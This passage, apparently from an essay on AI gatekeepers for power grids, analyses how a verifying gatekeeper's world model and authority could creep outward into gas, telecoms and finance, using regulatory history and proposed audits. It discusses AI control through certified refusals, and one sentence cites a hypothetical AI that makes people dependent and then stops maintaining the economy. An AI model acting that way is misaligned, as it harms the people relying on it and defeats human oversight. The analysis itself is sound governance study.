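Weather forecasters run some of the most detailed models of the physical world, but they have no power over their users. A grid operator, for example, is free to ignore a forecast. A gatekeeper could likewise model the gas and telecoms networks in full and still have only the power to refuse its own dispatcher's orders.

A gas compressor, unlike a storm, has an owner who could run it differently. Britain's CReDo project links data from energy, water and telecoms without having power over any of them, and it can stay that way because, unlike a gatekeeper, it doesn't have to approve anything. When a gatekeeper can't complete a proof because of what a neighbouring operator might do, someone has a reason to change what that operator does.

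### How dependence could turn into power

| Pressure | Authority it could produce | What resists it |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the neighbour's data | Observe | Trade secrets, security, competition law |
| Refusals cost the neighbour money | A requirement in practice, without any legal power | The neighbour's other customers, and the grid's own need for supply |
| A proof needs a promise from the neighbour | Impose requirements | Jurisdiction, and disputes over who pays |
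| An accident happens that the model foresaw | Whatever would have prevented it | Fear of liability, and other authorities that guard their territory |

A model of the gas network needs pressures, flows and maintenance dates, which only the gas company has. The company may have good reasons to withhold them. The data could help a saboteur, and a grid company that also trades power could profit from knowing that a rival's power station is about to lose its gas. In 2013, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, allowed interstate pipelines and grid operators to exchange private operating data voluntarily but, because of worries about competition, barred them from passing it to their own trading staff.

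A gatekeeper's refusals can put pressure on a neighbour even if the gatekeeper has no authority over it. In the invented grid with six gas-fired stations, adding a shared substation to the model cut the gas-fired power that the gatekeeper would allow from 2,400 to 1,800 megawatts. The whole cut fell on the four stations that depended on that substation. If they earn a margin of £20 per megawatt-hour, losing 600 megawatts for a five-hour evening peak costs their owners 600 × 5 × 20 = £60,000. Suppose that connecting one compressor to a different substation costs £1.2 million. Twenty such evenings would cost the owners as much, so they have good reason to press the gas company to do the work. Once the work is done, the gatekeeper allows 2,400 megawatts again, and its refusals have had much the same effect on the gas company as a requirement.

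This pressure won't always work. A gas company that sells most of its gas for heating may not care if four power-station customers are unhappy. On a very cold night, the grid may also need the gas so badly that its operators override the gatekeeper.

The operators could ask for a formal requirement instead, such as a minimum pressure on winter evenings. If the gas company agrees to a price, a contract is enough. Otherwise the operators need a law or a regulator to impose it, and the grid's regulator may have no jurisdiction over pipelines. The gas company will also object that it would pay while electricity customers benefited.

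Blame can also widen authority, though more slowly. Suppose the gatekeeper's model included the shared substation and produced a warning about it, but nobody fixed the problem and a blackout followed. An inquiry would find the warning in the records and ask why the people who had it couldn't act on it, and might recommend giving them the authority to do so. Liability can also have the opposite effect, because a company that knew about a danger is usually easier to sue than one that didn't. Its lawyers may prefer a smaller model, or may not want the company to have powers it could later be accused of failing to use.

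### Mandatory standards after the 2003 blackout

For most of its history, NERC had no power to enforce its reliability standards. According to *Natural Gas Reliability*, a report for the US Congress by Parfomak, Lawson and Ratner (2024), the industry formed NERC after a 1965 blackout that affected 30 million customers. Its job was to coordinate voluntary action. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended mandatory standards with penalties, and Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June, almost four years after the 2003 blackout.

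NERC went from advising grid companies to imposing requirements on them. Reliability coordinators, which each monitor a wide area of the grid, gained even more authority, something close to command over organisations with a narrower view. Under the standards, local grid companies and power stations must follow their coordinator's instructions unless doing so would endanger people, damage equipment or break the law. MISO had this monitoring role in 2003, when a faulty state estimator kept it from seeing the trouble in Ohio.

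The boundary hardly moved, however. Everyone who became subject to the standards was already part of the electricity system, and Congress left out much of that system. Parfomak and colleagues note that FERC's authority excludes the local distribution networks, where the great majority of power outages occur, because these fall under state jurisdiction. FERC also can't order anyone to build a power station or a line. If authority followed the causes of outages, Congress would have included the local networks first.

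The 2005 law covers users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators. This probably helps explain why, twenty years later, FERC could deal with data centres by issuing an order, without waiting for Congress. Of the American examples, this one fits the predicted sequence best. NERC asked grid planners in May 2026 to model data centres in more detail, and submitted proposed mandatory standards to FERC in November. But the sudden disconnections of 2024 and July 2026 might have led to the same proposal without any modelling.

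### Gas reliability rules after the Texas storm

Gas deserved more attention than data centres, since gas failures had contributed to the deadly Texas blackouts of February 2021. Yet no US federal agency has explicit authority over the reliability of the gas system. FERC regulates the rates of interstate pipelines and approves their routes, while the states are responsible for pipelines that stay within their borders.

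That November, members of Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 6084, to fill the gap. S&P Global reported that it would have covered pipelines carrying gas, hydrogen and petroleum, with an independent organisation proposing standards and FERC approving them. According to Utility Dive, FERC could also have ordered the organisation to develop new standards, and the organisation could have issued emergency ones. This arrangement was nearly the same as the one for electricity, but the bill didn't become law.

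FERC and NERC then asked the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB), an industry forum, to look for solutions. Its July 2023 report considered 20 recommendations. Electricity industry representatives strongly favoured further reliability measures, while gas representatives ranged from moderate support to moderate opposition. The forum's three chairs called the disagreement "profoundly disturbing" and concluded that gas needed stronger standards, similar to those for electricity.

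In September 2023, FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, said that someone, not necessarily FERC, had to have authority over gas reliability, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Call for Gas Reliability Oversight to Stem Outages* (2023). NERC's president backed him in NERC's *Statement on FERC October Open Meeting*. Phillips was still arguing for this authority in June 2024, according to Bright (2024), in *FERC chair wants Congress to create a new gas regulator*.

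The gas industry's objections closely match the resistance in the table. Pipeline associations argued that a new regulator would duplicate or conflict with existing ones, and that rules designed for electricity wouldn't suit gas. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America objected that some of the NAESB proposals might impose unjustifiable costs on the gas industry for the benefit of the electricity industry, and might exceed FERC's legal powers. The pipeline companies also argued, reasonably, that limited capacity and inadequate commercial arrangements were generally to blame for shortages. Many of the power stations that lost their gas in 2021 had not paid for firm supply.

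In 2023 Congress approved the completion of the Mountain Valley Pipeline from West Virginia to Virginia, partly to make gas supplies more reliable. It chose to add pipeline capacity instead of granting more authority, much as an operator might buy reserve instead of extending the model.

The clearest federal change since then concerns data. In May 2026, FERC made several of NAESB's standards mandatory for interstate pipelines. FERC's *Summaries May 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) describes their purpose as making it easier to find public data on gas and electricity coordination during extreme cold or emergencies. Pipelines had to file their plans by 1 September 2026, and the new terms take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Standards for Business Practices of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* (2026). Henry's *Proposed Rulemaking for Natural Gas* traces the effort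 to investigations of the 2021 storm and a later one. But the rule doesn't apply to pipelines within a single state, which deliver most of the gas that Texan power stations burn. After almost six years, federal regulators have improved the grid's ability to observe the gas network, but least in Texas, where the gas supply failed.

Texas itself went further. A 2021 state law set up a committee to map the facilities that supply the state's power stations, and in August 2022 the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, adopted the state's first rule requiring gas facilities to prepare for severe weather. Being on the map is part of what makes a facility subject to the rule, which is the most direct link between modelling and authority in any of these cases. However, the power went to the gas industry's own regulator, and neither ERCOT nor the electricity regulator gained authority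 over gas wells. Parfomak and colleagues report that the rule gets credit for the absence of blackouts in a January 2024 storm, though their source is a press release from the Texas Oil & Gas Association.

The European Union has also kept such rules within the gas sector. Since 2004 it has had rules on the security of gas supply, and these now include an infrastructure standard. A country must be able to meet its gas demand on a peak day of a kind that occurs once in 20 years, even after losing its largest single piece of gas infrastructure. In a simplified form, the test is

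(total daily capacity − capacity of the largest source) / peak daily demand ≥ 1.

If a country can bring in 500 million cubic metres of gas a day, its largest pipeline carries 120 million, and peak demand is 400 million, the ratio is 380/400 = 0.95. The country has to find another 20 million cubic metres a day. The demand figure includes gas for power stations, so the standard also protects the grid, but it gives grid operators no authority over pipelines.

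### Britain's National Energy System Operator

Britain deliberately gave one organisation a view of both systems. The Energy Act 2023 provided for a body independent of the network companies. That body, the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO), began work on 1 October 2024. It took over from National Grid ESO, which ran the electricity system during the 2019 power cut.

NESO's powers over electricity and gas differ a great deal. In electricity, it balances the grid from second to second and can instruct power stations to change their output, as National Grid ESO could before it. In gas, it plans for future supply and demand and advises on what investment the network will need, while a separate company, National Gas, still controls the pressures and flows. The Act also lets NESO require information from licensed energy companies. So when its responsibilities expanded into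 gas, NESO gained the authority to observe and advise there, but not to refuse or command.

Advice from a public body can be hard to ignore. Ofgem, the energy regulator, decides which investments network companies may charge to their customers, and it is likely to take NESO's advice seriously. A gas company that wants to recover its costs may therefore treat a recommendation as a requirement. This would be another case of pressure through somebody else's power to refuse, in this case Ofgem's. The arrangement has also been tested only by two years of planning. A gas failure that NESO had predicted but could only warn about would be a much harder test.

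### The boundary problem in finance

Financial regulators have struggled with the boundary of their authority for longer, and for a different reason. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, points out that effective rules put the companies they cover at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves to the companies outside. For example, if a rule makes bank loans more expensive, some borrowers will go to non-bank lenders, and the regulator will face the same risk where it has no authority.

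A grid could have this problem without any gas pipelines or telecoms links. NERC's proposed standards for data centres cover sites of 50 megawatts or more. A company that wants 500 megawatts of computing could avoid the standards by building eleven sites of about 45 megawatts instead of ten of 50. The smaller sites could still disconnect together. NERC would then have reason to lower the threshold, which would encourage owners to build even smaller sites.

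In boundary creep, the model expands because it has left out a real dependence, whereas in Goodhart's account the authority comes first and expands because people escape it. The two processes could reinforce each other. If a gatekeeper checks only the AI that dispatches large power stations, and its refusals are expensive, companies may shift work to home batteries and small generators that no gatekeeper checks. Those devices then become a larger disturbance, which the gatekeeper has to include in its proofs.

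### Supervising the banks' technology suppliers

Banks and insurers increasingly run on computers owned by a few cloud companies, so one failure could stop many of them at once. This kind of dependence drives boundary creep. The EU and Britain have both extended financial supervision to these suppliers, through laws that specify how far the supervisors' authority goes.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. European supervisors first collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts. They then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily firms could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists them as large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and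 makers of specialised financial technology. The supervisors had to map which suppliers firms depended on before they could decide whom to supervise, much as Texas did with its gas facilities.

The law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the supervisors strong powers to observe. They can demand documents and inspect premises, and they can fine a supplier that doesn't comply up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

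Their power to change what a supplier does is much weaker. They can recommend, for example, that it improve its security or change its terms. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the law sets no fine for declining. If the risk remains, national authorities can, as a last resort, order the banks and other financial firms they already supervise to stop using the supplier's service. A gatekeeper could put pressure on a gas company indirectly in the same way, by refusing to let the power stations rely on its gas.

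Under DORA, supervisors have less authority over companies further down a bank's supply chain. They can give orders to the bank, but they can only inspect and advise its cloud provider, and they deal with the provider's subcontractors mostly through the provider. They can ask for information about those subcontractors, and can recommend against hiring a new one outside the EU if it would seriously threaten financial stability. Their authority is also weaker outside the EU, where they can inspect a supplier's site only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object.

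On paper, British regulators can impose requirements on critical suppliers, which DORA's supervisors cannot do. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party. Three financial regulators, including the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), can then investigate the supplier and set and enforce rules for it (HM Treasury, 2024).

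The Treasury took a while to use this power. The regulators' rules came into force on 1 January 2025, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, but applied to nobody until the Treasury named a supplier. MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that the first anniversary was approaching without a single designation, despite warnings from lawmakers. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts that a large cloud outage in October 2025 and a critical parliamentary report in January 2026 preceded the first designations. These four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, for companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. It is hard to tell whether the outage sped up the decision, but the pattern fits the idea that blame prompts authorities to use powers they already have.

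Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list on 17 November 2026, bringing the total to nine. The list began with cloud computing and now also covers investment software, market data and payments. All nine companies supply financial firms directly. None is an electricity company, although all of them would stop working without electricity. So far the boundary has widened to include more kinds of direct supplier, but not the companies that supply them.

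The government's July press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, states that oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to finance. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that designation isn't the same as authorisation, and that banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The regulators will periodically review whether each supplier still meets the criteria, and the Treasury can remove suppliers from the list.

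There are other signs of further growth. The law sets no maximum number of designations, although the government expects the number to stay small. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of financial firms' most important AI systems, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). This makes AI companies plausible candidates for a later round. Cost may not hold the regulators back much either. Under DORA, suppliers pay the full cost of oversight, and British regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover theirs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

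### A model that changes faster than a statute

| Neighbour or group | Change in authority | Who gained it |
|---|---|---|
| US grid companies | From advice to requirements, 2007 | FERC and NERC |
| US data centres | Requirements proposed, November 2026 | FERC and NERC |
| US interstate gas pipelines | Better observation, from 2027 | FERC and grid operators |
| Texan gas facilities | Weather requirements, 2022 | The state's gas regulator |
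| Britain's gas network | Observation and advice, 2024 | NESO |
| Suppliers to EU financial firms | Observation and advice, 2025 | European financial supervisors |
| Suppliers to British financial firms | Requirements, 2026 | British financial regulators |

In all seven cases somebody has gained at least a little authority or stands to gain some, which suggests that modelling and power are related. But these cases attracted attention because something changed, and regulators have probably studied many more dependences and left them alone. None of the seven gave an organisation command over a neighbour in another industry. In most of them a legislature had to act before anyone could impose a requirement, and affected companies objected in the meantime. Gas pipelines have avoided federal reliability standards so far, and technology suppliers are subject to oversight only for certain services.

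A gatekeeper would face the same obstacles to gaining formal authority. Adding the gas network to its world model doesn't connect it to a compressor, and it would need a contract or a law before it could demand a minimum pressure. The heads of FERC and NERC campaigned for more authority for years, which a gatekeeper of the plain kind can't do. The company that runs it can, and a long record of refusals caused by one pipeline would be useful evidence.

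The comparison is much less reassuring about the pressure that refusals create. A gatekeeper already has the power to refuse, so a change to its model takes effect as soon as engineers install it. If they add the shared substation to the model on Tuesday, the owners of four power stations may lose £60,000 on Wednesday evening, with no new law, no consultation and perhaps no explanation. DORA gives a supplier 60 days to answer a recommendation, while a gatekeeper that checks an order every five minutes makes 17,280 decisions in that time.

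Human supervisors can cut off a supplier too, but they rarely want to, because a bank can't easily move to another cloud company and everyone would see the disruption. DORA requires them to consider that disruption before they act. A gatekeeper applies its specification to each order separately, and any one refusal usually does little harm. Together, the refusals could do a gas company a lot of harm, even if nobody decided to put pressure on it.

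One advantage of speed is that engineers can undo a change as quickly as they made it, whereas regulators seldom give up powers so easily. Ammann wants the infrastructure for world models to keep a full history of their versions, including abandoned ones, which would let a power station's owner trace a run of refusals to a particular change. The owner would still need somewhere to take the complaint, and Ammann's thesis lists accountability and contestability (the ability of affected people to challenge a decision) among the programme's open questions.

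## What could keep the boundary and the authority fixed?

Besides relying on contracts, a grid company can have the gatekeeper prove less, pay for reserve capacity to cover what the model leaves out, or make the grid less dependent on its neighbours. A regulator can also set rules for changing the model and the gatekeeper's powers. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some can still move the boundary outward.

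### Counting only the harm that the AI causes

Dalrymple's comparison with doing nothing is one way to narrow the specification. In simplified form, it requires

P(harm if the AI acts, and no harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where both outcomes assume the same weather, demand and equipment faults. Suppose a dispatcher considers two orders on a cold evening. Out of 100,000 possible versions of that evening, 50 end in a blackout if the dispatcher does nothing. The specification lets an order cause a blackout in at most 2.

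| Decision | Blackouts caused | Blackouts prevented | Blackouts in total | Meets the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Order A | 1 | 20 | 31 | Yes |
| Order B | 3 | 49 | 4 | No |

If the limit of 2 applied to all blackouts, none of the three decisions would meet it. With the comparison, the gatekeeper can approve order A. Order B would leave far fewer blackouts, but the gatekeeper has to refuse it because the specification ignores the blackouts an order prevents. This caution may suit an AI that nobody trusts yet, but on some evenings it makes blackouts more likely.

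Comparing outcomes with and without an order doesn't shrink the world model much. If an order makes the grid rely on gas, a compressor failure can cause a blackout that would not have happened without the order, so the compressors stay in the model. Engineers can leave out only harm that the order can't influence, such as a flood in a hospital basement.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. *Okay, I'll try to summarize your main points*, a forum comment, discusses an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it. Similarly, a dispatcher that stopped sending orders on a winter evening would meet the specification, because stopping counts as doing nothing. Engineers could instead compare the AI with the backup controller or a human team, provided the backup still works and the team stays in practice.

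Dalrymple also wanted the programme's specifications to focus on harm "caused from within the system itself". On a grid, this could mean covering the dispatcher's mistakes but not a pipeline failure. The model could then be much smaller, but its certificates would give no protection on a night like the one in Texas. Dalrymple proposed this as a focus for research, not as a permanent limit.

### Respecting the boundaries of others

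Dalrymple also uses "boundaries" to mean lines around people, and perhaps institutions, that an AI should not cross. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an online dialogue titled with his nickname, he says he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or excluding them from cooperation. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he suggested in 2022 that a limited set of features that people can understand might be enough to make existential safety very likely. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as saying that such rules would probably not make an AI prevent deaths from cancer, which happens inside a person's boundary, but could cover violence and pandemics.

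Rules like these would limit a gatekeeper's authority more than they limit its world model. The gatekeeper could know everything about a gas company's compressors and still have no right to start one without the company's consent. Dalrymple points out that a simple boundary rule would stop a surgeon from operating on a willing patient, so the rules need a way to recognise consent. A contract between a grid company and a gas company could serve this purpose.

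It is less clear whether cutting off a compressor's electricity crosses the gas company's boundary. Dalrymple agrees that protecting boundaries won't be enough for safety, and the dialogue gives clean air and water as examples of what else a specification may need. A commenter adds that some boundaries, such as property rights, depend on law and custom, and suggests building AI systems to match the ones the law already protects. This is probably the practical choice for a grid, because the law already settles who may operate a compressor.

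### Paying for margin

A grid company can buy extra reserve to cover the risks it doesn't model. In the invented grid with six gas-fired stations, running them all at full output required 1,400 megawatts of extra reserve without a gas model, but only 600 once the model included the shared substation. If reserve costs £50,000 per megawatt per year (another invented figure), the company pays £70 million a year without the model and £30 million with it. A gas model would save the company money if it cost less than £40 million a year and was right.

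Since its 2025 blackout, Spain has kept more conventional power stations running to steady the grid's voltage, which gives it a larger safety margin. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, calls this "reinforced operation". PwC reports that Spanish gas-fired stations generated 39% more in May to December 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

It is hard to tell what this margin costs. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports that changing the market's schedule to keep the grid secure cost €2,057 million in 2024 and €3,347 million in 2025. It says that reinforced operation was only a minor part of the 2025 cost, that costs had been rising since at least 2021, and that generators charged about two and a half times the average market price for this energy. Orkestra, a university research institute, argues that reinforced operation is artificially inflating Spanish electricity prices. Both could be right, since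 even a fifth of the 2025 total would be about €670 million.

The margin has no fixed end date. Redeia (2026), Red Eléctrica's parent company, says that reinforced operation will continue until the approved measures are in place and it is more certain that companies are following the rules. Spain is therefore running extra power stations partly because the operator doesn't know how the others will behave. By July 2026, only 17% of Spanish generating plants had applied for and qualified for a new voltage-control service that should reduce the need for the extra stations.

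This way of adding margin has also made the Spanish grid more dependent on gas. A gatekeeper there would now have more reason to model the gas supply than before the blackout, even though gas played no part in the blackout. Margin can therefore cause boundary creep as well as prevent it, depending on where the reserve comes from. Batteries would avoid this particular problem.

### Reducing the dependence itself

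Engineers can also remove a dependence, for example by connecting one of the two compressors to a different substation. *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), by the British telecoms regulator Ofcom, gives an idea of the cost on a national scale. It estimates the total for equipping all the country's mobile phone masts with backup power and running it for several years.

| Backup power | Estimated cost |
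|---|---|
| 15 minutes | £250–500 million |
| 1 hour | £1.1–2.2 billion |
| 2 hours | £1.7–3.4 billion |
| 4 hours | £2.2–4.4 billion |
| Up to 4 hours, enough for almost everyone to make emergency calls | About £1 billion |

About 20% of masts already had at least an hour of backup, and 5% had six hours or more. Four hours of backup would outlast most British power cuts, about 90% of which last between three minutes and three hours, but not a restart as long as Spain's or Portugal's in 2025. Ofcom estimates that a generator with three days of fuel would cost about £55,000 per mast, but some sites don't have the space or can't carry the weight.

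A grid company only needs to keep the links between its control rooms, substations and repair crews running, not every mast, and it could give those links their own network with long-lasting backup. A narrower purpose can save money. In the last row of the table, backup for emergency calls alone costs less than half the lowest estimate for four hours of full service.

A gatekeeper can rely on backup power only if it has a figure for how long the power lasts. Norway requires at least two hours at mobile sites and four in rural areas, and California requires 72 hours where the fire risk is high. Britain's revised guidance of June 2026, as quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026), expects "robust measures" against power cuts but gives no number of hours. A proof can use "at least two hours" as an assumption, but "robust" is too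 vague for that. Backup also adds small dependencies, such as servicing and fuel deliveries.

A more drastic measure is to build a grid that can separate into islands, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. But separate islands can't share reserve. If the largest power station on each of two islands generates 800 megawatts, they need 1,600 megawatts of reserve between them, whereas a joined grid needs 800 if only one station fails at a time. The Texas grid is almost an island, and during the 2021 storm it could import very little power. Separating only in an emergency lets the islands share reserve the rest of the time, but once they separate, each has to balance its supply and demand within seconds.

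### Who should draw the line?

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, recommends drawing a system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. The losses they try to prevent may still occur outside that boundary. The engineers of a nuclear power station can't control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. They therefore treat any release as a hazard if it would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions.

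For a grid, this means treating an interrupted supply to a hospital as a hazard without modelling the hospital's generators. The gas network also stays outside the boundary as long as the grid company has no control over it. But the phrase "some control" could still let the boundary creep. If a gas company rewires its compressors because of a gatekeeper's refusals, the grid company arguably has some control over those compressors, and the same rule would then put them inside the boundary.

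The systems thinkers Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) argue in *Critical Systems Heuristics* that every model leaves something out, and that acting on a model serves some people better than others. They offer twelve questions about who benefits, who decides, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. For a grid gatekeeper, this last group might include the gas company's staff and the residents of whichever district loses power first.

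i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) concludes that choosing a boundary is "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity". This is only half true of a gatekeeper. A model that misses a shared substation can produce a false guarantee, however democratic the process that approved it. But once engineers know about the substation, someone has to decide whether electricity customers pay for more reserve or the gas company pays for new wiring, and engineering can't settle that.

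### Separate permission to model and to act

Dalrymple's thesis already has human teams auditing the world model, and wants groups of stakeholders to make go/no-go decisions about each deployment. A regulator could build on this by requiring a public statement of the boundary, with separate approval for what the gatekeeper models and what it may do. An entry for the gas network might look like this:

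| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| In the model | Three compressors and the substations that supply them |
| Outside input | The rest of the gas network |
| Authority | Read pressures, but not refuse or command anything the gas company does |
| Reason | Two compressors share a substation |
| Approval | Energy regulator, for one year |

This limits formal authority, but not the pressure from refusals, which can start as soon as engineers install a larger model. One remedy is to run the new model alongside the old one for three months, without letting it refuse anything, and publish which orders it would have refused and who would have lost money. Waiting three months would be reckless if the new model reveals an immediate danger, so the regulator could let such an extension take effect at once but lapse after 30 days unless the regulator renews it.

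Spain has tried something similar with its operating rules. In October 2025, at Red Eléctrica's request, the Spanish energy regulator approved urgent changes to reduce sudden swings in voltage. According to CNMC's *Acuerdo de 29 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), the changes were to last 30 days, with 15-day extensions up to a limit of three months. Red Eléctrica had to justify each extension in a report, and the regulator granted all four it requested. Red Eléctrica had already proposed making the changes permanent in its first request.

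In January 2026, as the limit approached, CNMC (2026) approved an adjusted version, still temporary, with a review within a year. Rules that could originally last three months may therefore last fifteen. The renewals may well have been right, because Red Eléctrica reported that the sudden swings had not returned and costs had not risen. But Red Eléctrica had wanted the rules, and a period without swings doesn't show whether the rules are still necessary or the problem has gone away.

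The expiry dates made Red Eléctrica report regularly, and the regulator adjusted the rules after hearing from the companies affected. But the dates were much less effective at ending the rules. For a gatekeeper, the regulator could get evidence from someone other than the grid company and have engineers check whether recent certificates would still hold without the extension.

### The case for letting the boundary grow

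Suppose the specification covers only frequency, and the grid is 300 megawatts short on a cold evening. The dispatcher proposes cutting power to a district that contains a water treatment works. The frequency would stay within its band, so the gatekeeper issues a valid certificate, and by morning half a million people have no safe water. Anyone with a map could have foreseen this, so saying that water was outside the boundary would be a poor defence, especially if the grid company had kept it there to save money or avoid liability.

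Well-drawn boundaries can also leave gaps between organisations. Midgley's *Systems Thinking for Community Involvement in Policy Analysis* describes a project in Manchester, where about 2,000 children under sixteen lived on the streets in a single year. They weren't in school, so the schools didn't have to deal with them, and they were too young for the housing authority. Every agency could show that the children were somebody else's responsibility. Gatekeepers for power, water and gas could leave a similar gap if each protected only its own network.

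A fixed boundary also goes out of date. One drawn before Virginia's data centres grew would have left out a possible loss of thousands of megawatts. West Churchman, a founder of this school of systems thinking, thought an ethical analyst should push a boundary out as far as possible without making action impossible, because it determines whose interests count.

Midgley also recounts that in the 1950s and 1960s, local governments, especially in California, paid for giant models of whole cities that were meant to include everything but had no particular purpose. Most were unreliable, and when one failed, the modellers tended to say it had not been comprehensive enough. This closely resembles boundary creep. It ended when people stopped believing the excuse, and later modellers built smaller models for particular purposes. A gatekeeper at least has a purpose, and engineers can use its specification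 to test whether a new detail matters.

The case for expanding the world model is convincing as an objection to a boundary that nobody can move, and in situations where the dispatcher's own orders could harm people who rely on neighboring systems. It is much weaker as a case for giving the gatekeeper more authority. To protect the waterworks, the gatekeeper needs a list of critical circuits, a specification that covers them, and its existing power to refuse its own dispatcher's orders. Authority matters more when the danger starts in a neighboring system, as when a gas company is about to shut a pipeline in cold weather. But a regulator or a contract can deal with that without giving the gatekeeper any power over the pipeline.

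### Signs of creep that an auditor could measure

Some growth in the model is a response to a changing grid. If ten large data centres connect in a year, engineers may have to add ten neighbours to the model. In creep, each addition exposes the need for the next. To tell the two apart, an auditor should record why engineers made each addition.

| What to measure | How | Sign of creep |
|---|---|---|
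| Chains of extensions | Record which earlier extension exposed the need for each new one | The longest chain grows every year |
| Unused detail | Remove one neighbour at a time and recheck a sample of certificates | Neighbours that make no difference stay in the model |
| Refusals | Recheck refused orders with last year's model | More refusals come from extensions, and they fall on the same few companies |
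| Authority | Compare the gatekeeper's powers before and after each extension | Its powers over a neighbour grow soon after engineers model it |
| Expiry | Count the temporary extensions that lapse | None ever does |

Suppose a gatekeeper refuses 1,000 orders in a year, 300 of which would have passed under last year's model. If 240 of those 300 affect power stations on a single pipeline, the pipeline's owner is probably under pressure to change something. The refusals may still be correct, as they were when four stations depended on one substation. The auditor would have to check whether the danger is real before calling the new refusals boundary creep.

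The test for unused detail also has to include the coldest nights in its sample, because a gas model may make no difference on 360 days of the year and prevent a blackout on one of the other five. Setting the thresholds for all these measures before the gatekeeper starts work also helps. After a few years, the grid company will have cut its reserve to match the larger model, and will have to buy that reserve back if a neighbour is removed from the model.
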